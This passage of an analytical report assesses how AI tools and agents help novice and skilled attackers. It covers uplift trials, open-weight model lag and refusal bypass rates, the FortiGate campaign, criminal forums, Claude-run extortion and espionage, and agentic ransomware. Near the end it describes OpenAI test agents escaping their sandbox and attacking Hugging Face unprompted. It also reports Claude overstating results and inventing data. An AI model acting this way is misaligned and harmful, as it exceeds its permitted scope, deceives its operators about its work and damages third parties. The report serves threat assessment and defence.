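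The harder chains provide firmer evidence, although they too showed no significant uplift. If 2 of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a hard chain, the true completion rate for similar people would probably still be below 9 percent. A large trial might find that AI doubles the completion rate, but the chatbots of 2025 clearly did not enable most novices to complete those attacks in the eight hours they had. A real attacker can take weeks, and we can't tell from the trial whether AI would help more or less over that time.

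### Similar trials

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an earlier comparison from June 2023, in which participants with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources.

Biologists have done more of these trials, out of concern that AI could help people make biological weapons. Their trials also show a gap between answering questions and completing a practical task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which 57 novices did their tasks on a computer, and AI made them about four times as accurate. In a larger trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with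 only the internet. Those with AI seemed somewhat more likely to get through the intermediate steps.

In RAND's trial, as in the laboratory one, AI helped people make progress but rarely got them to the end. Laboratory work still needs a person to do the physical steps, but every step of RAND's attack chains took place on a computer, where an agent can do the work itself.

### The same challenges, with agents

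*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by running the same challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as agents. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had finished in eight hours. Running all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person watched the agents but only had to deal with programs that stopped responding. The agents used models that were publicly available at the time, unlike Mythos Preview.

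| | Trial, 2025–26 | Retest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half with chatbots | AI agents with minimal supervision |
| Newest models | August 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Time | Eight hours for the harder chains | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | All solved |
| Random assignment | Yes | No |

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to these abilities. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Novices no longer need someone else's exploit, because an agent can write and run one on request.

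One model also used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Defenders who repair a system incompletely could give later intruders the same advantage. If Marlow removed one intruder but left a changed setting behind, the next intruder's agent might find it and start from there. Reuse also skews the measurements, because the time and cost recorded for an agent that builds on another's work understate what a fresh start would take.

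### What had changed

The retest used newer models than the trial, and they acted as agents instead of giving advice. Because RAND changed both at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

AISI's measurements give some idea of how much the models had improved. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for cyber tasks at 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after the newest models in the trial. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, its time horizon should have been about 2.4 times as long as theirs.

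That is a big improvement, but it seems too small to explain a change from almost no successes to all of them. The chatbots of 2025 may have had much of the necessary knowledge, but the participants had to draw it out and apply it, which an agent does for itself. RAND could test this explanation by running Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent on the harder chains. If the explanation is right, the model would solve some of them. The calculation is only a rough guide, however. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

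### From a solved challenge to a real attack

No novices took part in the retest. The researchers chose the prompts, started the agents and noticed when a program had stopped responding. Their prompts needed no knowledge of hacking, but a beginner might set up the tool badly or stop a run that was going well. Installing Claude Code still puts off some people without technical experience, though RAND points out that a chatbot can help them install it. A trial that randomly gave novices either an agent or a chatbot would measure the uplift directly.

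Like AISI's earlier ranges, the challenges had a clear goal and a guaranteed solution, which a beginner facing Marlow would not have. Nobody was defending the systems either, and Sperisen and colleagues think useful tests now need active defenders. Some agents in AgentCyberRange kept setting off decoys, which suggests that an alert security team would catch some novices, because someone who doesn't understand what an agent is doing can't tell it how to attract less attention.

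Many targets have no such team. The FortiGate campaign of 2026, in which an attacker with limited skills used AI tools against real companies, is better evidence of what happens to such targets than either RAND study.

### Refusals

Safeguards hindered participants in the first trial, mostly by delaying them. Half of the people with AI (about 39) had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40 percent of those (about 16) had to follow up three or more times.

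The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, as ordinary users get them. The uplift might have been larger without refusals. Comparing participants who met refusals with participants who met none can't show how much larger, because refusals weren't random. Someone who gets further into an attack asks for more obviously harmful help and so meets more refusals.

In the retest, Claude Code needed only simple prompts to solve every challenge. This is weak evidence about how well safeguards would stop a real attack, because capture-the-flag exercises are a normal way to learn security, and a developer who blocked all help with them would also block students and defenders. The agent does much the same things in an exercise as in a crime, so a safeguard has to distinguish the two by whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack.

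The *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, finds that every leading US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. But a model that refuses to carry out an attack may still help find flaws. RAND recommends that developers continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities while concentrating on not enabling new would-be attackers. Onboarding uplift makes this difficult, because a beginner's first questions are often innocent ones about how a network or a command works.

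### How far behind open-weight models are

Someone who meets refusals can switch to an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that users can often train the refusals out of such a model easily, and that the developer can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

In practice, AISI hardly needed to remove anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI just asked again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks it was given. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor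 of Z.ai, got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than closed ones. AISI measures their lag by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks on cyber ranges such as The Last Ones. The short tasks ranged from ones for people with little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a comparison on three newer ranges with stronger defences.

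| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Newer ranges | 4 months |

The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and AISI's latest results suggest it has stayed about the same since. AISI considers the results from The Last Ones weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

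Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved the challenges in RAND's retest. By June 2026, when RAND published the result, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks (first row of the table). It did less well in long attacks, so it might still have failed some of RAND's chains. But any protection that Anthropic's safeguards gave novices' targets was probably going to last only months.

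In the newest comparison, which involves harder attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed an attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts (Martin 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few for this difference to be meaningful, but the two models are evidently at a similar level. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each success cost about $42. Neither model solved Zero Energy. There were no human defenders.

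A steady lag can also be misleading. If abilities double every 4.7 months, a model that trails by about five months can handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model can, and that ratio stays the same as both improve. Marlow's defences change slowly, so the level that unrestricted models have reached matters to the company regardless of what the best closed models can do.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculates an average cost of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A novice can afford dozens of failed runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

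## A low-skilled attacker with AI tools: the FortiGate campaign of 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall is a device that controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also let employees connect from home. The American company Fortinet makes FortiGates. The firewalls in this campaign belonged to real organisations, unlike the practice systems in RAND's retest, which had guaranteed solutions.

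The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS investigators found a server where the attacker kept tools, attack plans and victims' data unencrypted and open to anyone. They concluded that the attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money and with no known link to a state. They rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking programs and automate routine tasks, so was not a complete beginner.

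### Guessed passwords

The investigators saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. A program searched the internet for the firewalls' administrator login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The owners had left these pages open to the internet and required no second proof of identity, so a correct guess was enough to get in. The attacker took over about 15 firewalls a day. The number of affected organisations is less certain, because some owned several of the firewalls and others seem to have relied on a company that manages networks for many clients.

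A firewall is more useful to an attacker than a clerk's computer. The firewall's settings file contains passwords for administrators and for employees who connect from home, and it describes the layout of the network. If the group attacking Marlow Pumps had guessed the password to the company's firewall, it could have entered the network as an employee without phishing anyone or exploiting a flaw.

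Once inside victims' networks, the FortiGate attacker took over Active Directory in several organisations and copied its complete database of login secrets. This was easy in at least one case, because the password for the most powerful administrator account was either weak or also stored in the firewall. The attacker then targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often destroy backups first so that victims can't restore their files without paying. AWS therefore suspects that the attacker was preparing for ransomware, but it describes no encrypted files or ransom demands. The campaign is good evidence about breaking in, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could have negotiated or collected a ransom.

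### What the AI services supplied

The attacker used at least two AI services. They used one to write tools, plan attacks and help with daily operations, and consulted another when they needed help moving through a particular network.

The plans contained step-by-step instructions, time estimates, expected chances of success and an order of priority, and referred to academic research on AI hacking agents. Once, the attacker gave a service the complete internal map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that their existing tools couldn't. This request is hard to see as innocent, so safeguards should have had a good chance of catching it. They evidently didn't stop the campaign, although AWS doesn't report how often the services refused.

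AI probably helped the attacker most with programming. The server held so many custom programs, in several languages, that investigators would normally have suspected a well-funded development team. The code was not good. Comments repeated the names of the functions they described, more work had gone into the layout of the output than into what the programs did, and the programs failed on unusual input. These failures mattered little in this campaign, because the attacker had hundreds of similar devices to try and could skip those on which the programs failed.

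The programs also decoded the settings files stolen from the firewalls and organised the passwords and network details inside. If a person needed half an hour for each file, 600 files would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, but the whole campaign lasted five and a half weeks. The attacker also had AI write reports on the operations, a chore Conti's managers had to do themselves.

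### Where the help ran out

Attacks on anything beyond the simplest targets mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, some owners had already fixed the flaw or closed the connection, and some flaws didn't exist in the victim's version of the software. In a final assessment of one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected", with no flaw that offered a way in.

According to AWS, the AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The attacker couldn't turn the source code of a custom exploit into a working program, work out why an attempt had failed, or think of another route. People with chatbots in RAND's first trial may have had the same problem.

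The attacker used AI mainly for advice and to build tools, which partly explains their failures. An agent can read error messages itself and try again, as the agents in RAND's retest did, so a similar person with a good agent might get further.

The unprotected server was a different kind of failure, because any chatbot could have explained how to encrypt files or restrict access, but the attacker apparently didn't think to ask. Operational security depends heavily on noticing such omissions, and a model that only answers questions doesn't help someone who can't see them.

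### Skipping the hard targets

When the attacker met a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one. With enough targets, this can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose an expert spends two weeks on each company and succeeds 60 percent of the time. In 50 working weeks, the expert gets into 15 companies. If a beginner uses programs to attack 5,000 companies in the same year and succeeds against 1 percent of them, the beginner gets into 50, even though their chance against any particular company is a sixtieth of the expert's.

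This only works if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. A spy service that wants Marlow's pump designs gains nothing from breaking into a hotel on another continent. The attacker must also lose little from each failed attempt and have plenty of weak targets to try.

Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, reports a case in which failed attacks cost the attackers very little. NorForge, a consultancy that specialises in isolating AI agents, found criminals using an open-source agent program that needs only a goal. These criminals too had left their systems unprotected, so the researchers could read their requests. Some requests were only two or three words long, asking for credit cards or cryptocurrency, and the agent found both. About 90 percent of the attacks failed, but the criminals spent an average of only $4.17 per target and about $50 per success. At that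 rate, attacking 1,000 targets would cost $4,170 and produce about 83 successes.

Most of the flaws the agent found were basic mistakes that developers have known how to avoid for years. The 2016 theft of data from Uber, which Sanabria also describes, suggests how many openings of this kind criminals leave unused. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a program that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, a website where companies store their software code, and more than 100,000 of the logins worked. The criminals listed the organisations these logins gave access to, ranked them by the popularity of their websites, and attacked Uber because it ranked first. By the time they were arrested, they had used only one other login.

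Sanabria tells the story as a security adviser, not from court findings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for the uncertainty to matter much. In 2016 the criminals had to pay a programmer, whereas a model could now write the program. An agent could also try many of the remaining logins. Ordinary companies used to have some protection because attackers had more targets than they could pursue, and cheap agents reduce that protection.

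Scale helps less at the end of an attack. Someone who gets into 50 companies still has to find out which have valuable files, pressure their managers and launder the money. The approach also depends on finding weak devices. This attacker couldn't exploit better-protected ones, so if every FortiGate owner had closed the login page to outsiders and required a second proof of identity, the attacker would probably have had to look for another kind of weak device.

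### Google's evidence that others do the same

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 8 September 2026 that attackers were using AI to do the work of larger groups (SecurityWeek, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In the report's central example, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a team of AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. The FortiGate attacker had been unable to solve such problems even with AI advice.

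But an attacker with few resources may still be skilled. This one had to get into the cloud systems before the agents could start, and had to give the agents instructions that worked. SecurityWeek attributes the theft to TeamPCP, a group that writes its own malware and has tampered with widely used collections of open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* mentions only an unnamed criminal. If TeamPCP was responsible, the case shows how much a few capable people can do with agents, but is weak evidence of what beginners can do.

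ITPro reports that Google's John Hultquist thinks we can assume all attackers use AI in some way. That is plausible, but it counts attackers who only have a chatbot correct the spelling in an email, so we can't infer from it how many attackers can now do something they couldn't before.

The known cases may also make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. Investigators learned about the FortiGate attacker and NorForge's criminals because both had left their systems open. Attackers who used AI just as heavily but protected their servers would be missing from the evidence.

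Commercial interests may lead companies to overstate the threat of AI attacks. AWS ends its report by recommending several of its own security products. Google sells both AI models and protection against attackers who use AI, and NorForge sells a service that isolates agents. These companies benefit when customers worry about AI attacks, and outsiders usually can't check the underlying data.

Much of AWS's account of the FortiGate campaign is still credible, partly because it gives readers little reason to buy expensive security products. The attacker failed against targets that followed ordinary good practice, and the owners could have prevented the break-ins with settings that cost little. The weakest claim is that a campaign of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. AWS has no comparable attacker without AI to measure against, and criminals were automating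 password guessing long before chatbots existed.

### What people on criminal forums do with AI

Researchers who read criminals' conversations find much less change. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that contained AI-related words and started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these, and one also read more than 20,000 others. The team later added discussions up to 10 July 2026.

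They found little evidence that AI had helped beginners overcome a lack of skill. Ready-made programs already circulated on the forums, and beginners found these more useful than code from a chatbot, which they couldn't correct when it failed. People who could already program saved time by using AI much as other programmers do, to look up errors and write routine code, often for legal projects.

AI had made more difference to fraud and small money-making schemes. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising revenue, automate social media accounts, write e-books and keep up romance scams. Many of these schemes earn little per website or victim, so they already relied on automation before language models existed. Some earn only a few hundred dollars a week even with AI, and members complained that competition and Google's AI summaries were reducing their income.

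The study also casts doubt on Google's claim, made in November 2025, that the market for chatbots made specially for criminals had matured and lowered the barrier for attackers with little skill or money. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of advertisements and requests for free access, but hardly any accounts of people using the products successfully. The advertisements alone are little evidence that the products make buyers better hackers. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". An earlier study that the researchers cite examined 212 services for getting around safeguards and found that they relied on only eight underlying systems.

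Safeguards seem to have discouraged many forum members. From late 2024, they complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Members could run open-weight models on their own computers instead, but found them slower and less capable. This is consistent with the FortiGate campaign, since the same safeguards can put off many casual users and fail to stop a persistent one.

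In the first half of 2026, many members began using Claude for programming. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it, and a common story was that someone had finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it.

### The sceptics' case and its limits

The best argument for scepticism about AI's effect on everyday cybercrime is that criminals have rarely needed much technical skill, because they can copy or rent what more skilled people have made. They have trouble instead with finding customers, replacing banned accounts and turning access into money. If that is right, even a model that hacks perfectly would change everyday crime less than one would expect from its test scores. The FortiGate campaign fits this argument fairly well, since the attacker used guessed passwords and standard programs, and no payment is known. Hughes and colleagues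 found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of everyday cybercrime by mid-2026, despite a few widely reported cases, and their main advice to governments and companies is not to panic.

The Uber case can support either side. If the criminals left 100,000 logins unused because most of them were worth little, finding more would hardly have helped. If they had too little time, agents could have made a large difference. Both were probably true to some extent. The criminals chose the most promising company first, so the others were presumably less profitable, but it may still be worth spending $4 on an agent to use a login that doesn't justify a day of a person's time.

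Forums are also an incomplete source. The researchers acknowledge that they did not see closed groups or people who communicate only in private, and that successful users may keep quiet. They reply that if AI tools were transforming hacking, someone would be selling them or publishing guides, as happened with earlier criminal services. That inference is reasonable for products that are hard to make, but weaker for programs that a model can write on request, because users don't need a seller. The FortiGate attacker had a large collection of custom tools and could have built it without posting on a forum.

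Forum members say that people who don't understand code can't repair what a chatbot gives them, and the FortiGate attacker likewise couldn't repair failed exploits. Arete, a security company with a commercial reason to stress the danger, also concludes from the campaign that AI improves efficiency at scale but doesn't replace the technical skill needed to exploit systems.

This may not remain true. The FortiGate campaign ended in February 2026, and the forum data end in July, when forum members still used agents mostly for routine administration and for running automated accounts. In October, Sanabria described cases in which NorForge's criminals, who had almost no technical ability, got into systems because an agent did the work. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

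## Operations run mostly by an AI agent: extortion and espionage in 2025 and 2026

The FortiGate attacker used AI mainly to get advice and build tools. In two campaigns that Anthropic reported the year before, an AI agent did much of the work inside victims' networks. These campaigns also provide evidence about skills that cyber ranges mostly leave out, such as turning stolen files into money and deciding what is worth doing next.

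### One extortionist and at least 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who did what the group attacking Marlow Pumps wants to do. Working alone with Claude Code, the criminal broke into organisations, copied their files and threatened to publish them, without encrypting anything. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

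The operator gave Claude Code written instructions with preferred methods and priorities. Claude still made many of the decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take.

At Conti, researchers looked up a victim's revenue to choose a demand, and negotiators bargained with the victim. Claude could work from the stolen files, which reveal more than public sources about what a victim can afford and what it most wants to hide. It sorted thousands of personal, medical and financial records from several organisations and used the financial data to calculate the ransom demands. These ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

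Claude also wrote a different note for each victim, citing the victim's exact finances and number of employees and making threats based on the regulations in its industry. Each note set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties for delay. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, the note to a defence contractor threatens to inform export regulators, competitors and the press, and presents the demand as a small part of what publication would cost the company.

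For some victims, Claude wrote a "profit plan" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files, and estimated the income from each option.

An invented example shows why the size of the demand matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Marlow would pay $75,000, a 30 percent chance that it would pay $200,000 and a 5 percent chance that it would pay $500,000. On average, the three demands would bring in $37,500, $60,000 and $25,000. A group that misjudged Marlow's finances and asked for $500,000 could therefore expect less than half of what it would get, on average, by asking for $200,000. A model that reads the company's accounts can help the group avoid this mistake.

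However, the evidence doesn't extend past the ransom demands. Anthropic gives no figure for ransoms paid, so readers can't tell whether Claude's amounts were well chosen or only looked well reasoned. Claude suggested points to raise in negotiations, but the report describes no bargaining with a victim. Victims may offer half, ask for proof that the files will be deleted, or stop answering, and writing a good ransom note doesn't show that a model can handle these responses. The operator would also still have had to launder any payment.

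An AI model that supplies these skills helps a lone criminal more than an established gang. Conti's negotiators received at most 1 percent of a ransom, so such a gang would save little by replacing one with AI. A lone criminal who uses AI does not have to recruit anyone or trust an accomplice who could cheat or talk to the police.

Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. That seems justified if impact is measured by the number of victims. The case is weaker evidence of what beginners can do with AI, because the operator's instructions covered the methods in some detail, which suggests they already knew how to attack a network.

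### Thirty targets and a few human decisions

People did even less of the work in the second campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

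The group had built a system around Claude Code. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as looking for flaws, testing a password or copying a database, and gave them to several copies of Claude. It kept track of what had been done, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The times in the table come from two examples in the report.

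| Part of the operation | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, and used it (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
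| Taking data | Copied a database and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Reviewed the results and decided what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

If a person spends ten minutes on an attack that takes Claude four hours, that person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once. Even a state that already employs skilled intruders could then run many more attacks with the same staff.

Anthropic based the figure of 80 to 90 percent on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second. The figure therefore measures activity and doesn't show how much each contribution mattered. By the same measure, Stern did very little of Conti's work, even though he led the group.

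### What the people kept for themselves

Choosing the targets required knowing what the group's government wanted, and that information was not on any victim's network. Claude could sort a company's documents by likely intelligence value, but someone first had to decide that a chemical manufacturer was worth targeting.

People also built the system that directed Claude. The group used mostly open-source security tools and wrote its own code to connect them to the model and coordinate the work, which was more software engineering than hacking. Once a group has built such a system, it can use the system against any number of targets or give it to people who couldn't have built it.

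Checking results was the hardest skill to hand over to the AI. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to verify everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

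Some false claims are easier to expose than others. A program can test a password by trying to log in, although a failed login may alert the victim. Checking whether a document is really secret takes someone who knows the subject. If Claude told the group attacking Marlow that a pump design was a valuable trade secret when the manufacturer had published it in a catalogue years earlier, the group could base its whole demand on a worthless file.

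The operators may have kept the approval points because Claude's judgement was poor, or because a mistake against a foreign government agency could have serious diplomatic consequences. An intelligence service would probably want an officer to approve these steps even if the model were very reliable. The extortionist had less to lose, and let Claude choose data and calculate demands. So the division of labour in these two campaigns partly reflects how much risk the operators would accept, and is an imperfect guide to what the model could do.

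Anthropic also warns that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks like this one. The campaign itself is little evidence of that, because its operators were well resourced and apparently passed their access on to other teams, which suggests they belonged to a larger organisation.

### The researchers who doubted the report

The computer scientist Toby Murray noted that many security specialists were unimpressed and found the AI's role unclear, although other respected experts took the campaign as a warning (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

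One complaint was that the report was of little practical use. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The group's reliance on common tools partly answers the complaint, because thousands of legitimate testers use the same programs and the file fingerprints wouldn't identify the group. Server addresses might still have helped, so the complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's account is wrong.

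Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful, and it ends the report by urging companies to try AI for defence. But it also admits that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards for a time and that Claude invented results, both of which reflect badly on its product. Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 percent figure, which rests on Anthropic's own records, and this is a more serious problem than the possible marketing motive. A column in SC Media, written within a day of the report's publication, pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from governments and victims and with analysis by independent researchers.

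Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. His doubt was reasonable in November 2025, when many specialists found AI agents unreliable, but within months agents were completing whole attack chains in RAND's retest and on AISI's ranges. Those tests used newer models than the spies had, so the results make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

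*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that a few successes among dozens of targets undercut the claim of dangerous new capabilities. If five of the 30 attacks succeeded, the rate was about 17 percent. That might disappoint a criminal attacking easy targets, but one success could justify the campaign for a spy service attacking large technology companies and government agencies. The rate can't settle the argument because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have entered without AI.

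Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases of this kind among the operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company found that attackers increasingly use AI to direct and carry out large parts of their operations, with people often acting as overseers. One suspected Russian campaign targeted more than 20 organisations. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's report concludes that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic's earlier study of banned accounts had suggested the same.

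These reports make it less likely that the 2025 campaigns were unusual, but they come from the same company and, as evidence, have the same weaknesses. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are useful partly because other organisations investigated them.

### A ransom that could not buy anything back

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes what Sysdig believes is the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. In late June, an agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, collected passwords and keys there, and then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted entire databases.

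Sysdig thinks a model was in control, for several reasons. The agent's code contained plain-language explanations of each step, including why some databases were more valuable than others, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent ran more than 600 different pieces of code. When a login failed, it issued a correct fix 31 seconds later. Its corrections fitted each failure, whereas a prepared script can be just as fast but can't diagnose a fault its writer didn't foresee. Together these signs are strong evidence that nobody was typing the commands.

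The agent was much worse at extortion. It generated the encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. Future victims will be less likely to pay a gang that does this.

The payment address is identical to a well-known example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, though it also belongs to a real wallet. Clark can't tell whether the operator supplied the address or the model reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

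Feedback probably explains why the agent made quick repairs but issued a useless ransom demand. A failed login produces an error message within a second. Losing the key produces no error, and the consequences appear only when a victim pays and asks for the data. Someone experienced in extortion would think about that exchange before encrypting anything. The model evidently didn't, although the extortionist of August 2025 had shown that a model can produce elaborate plans for getting paid when a person directs it.

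People were also more involved than the description suggests. Clark told the news site CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim (CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The password for the database server didn't come from the first server, and probably came from an earlier break-in. The Chinese group's operators kept most of these tasks for themselves. Those operators also checked Claude's results. If anyone checked the agent's results in this case, they didn't notice that the key had been lost.

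Clark concludes that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. This victim lost its data, so the conclusion holds for causing damage, but it is much less certain for making money. Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks, so it has an interest in the more alarming conclusion.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The second incident happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and no criminal was behind it. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

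OpenAI had been testing models with reduced cyber safeguards on ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit-building tasks. Some agents got out of the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test and attacked the company to look for it, though nobody had told them to. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

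In the other three operations, people picked the victims or at least decided what kind of victim to target. Here the agents selected a target to help them reach a goal of their tasks, which is a form of planning. They then carried out the plan against a working company. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

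The evidence is better than for the 2025 campaigns, because the victim and the developer both published accounts and outside researchers examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The researchers relied on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts and say these tools were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

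The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents divided their assignments further and passed parts on. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming a task and for telling one another to stop. Some ran experiments that might spoil their own test result because the information would help the rest.

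At Conti, Mango and the other managers did this kind of work. The incident shows that agents can supply more of a cyber force's organisational structure than one would have expected, since this had seemed the part that a model could least replace. But these agents had almost the same goal, no wages to dispute and no reason to fear that a colleague would steal the money. They also had resources that few criminals could match, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for its tests.

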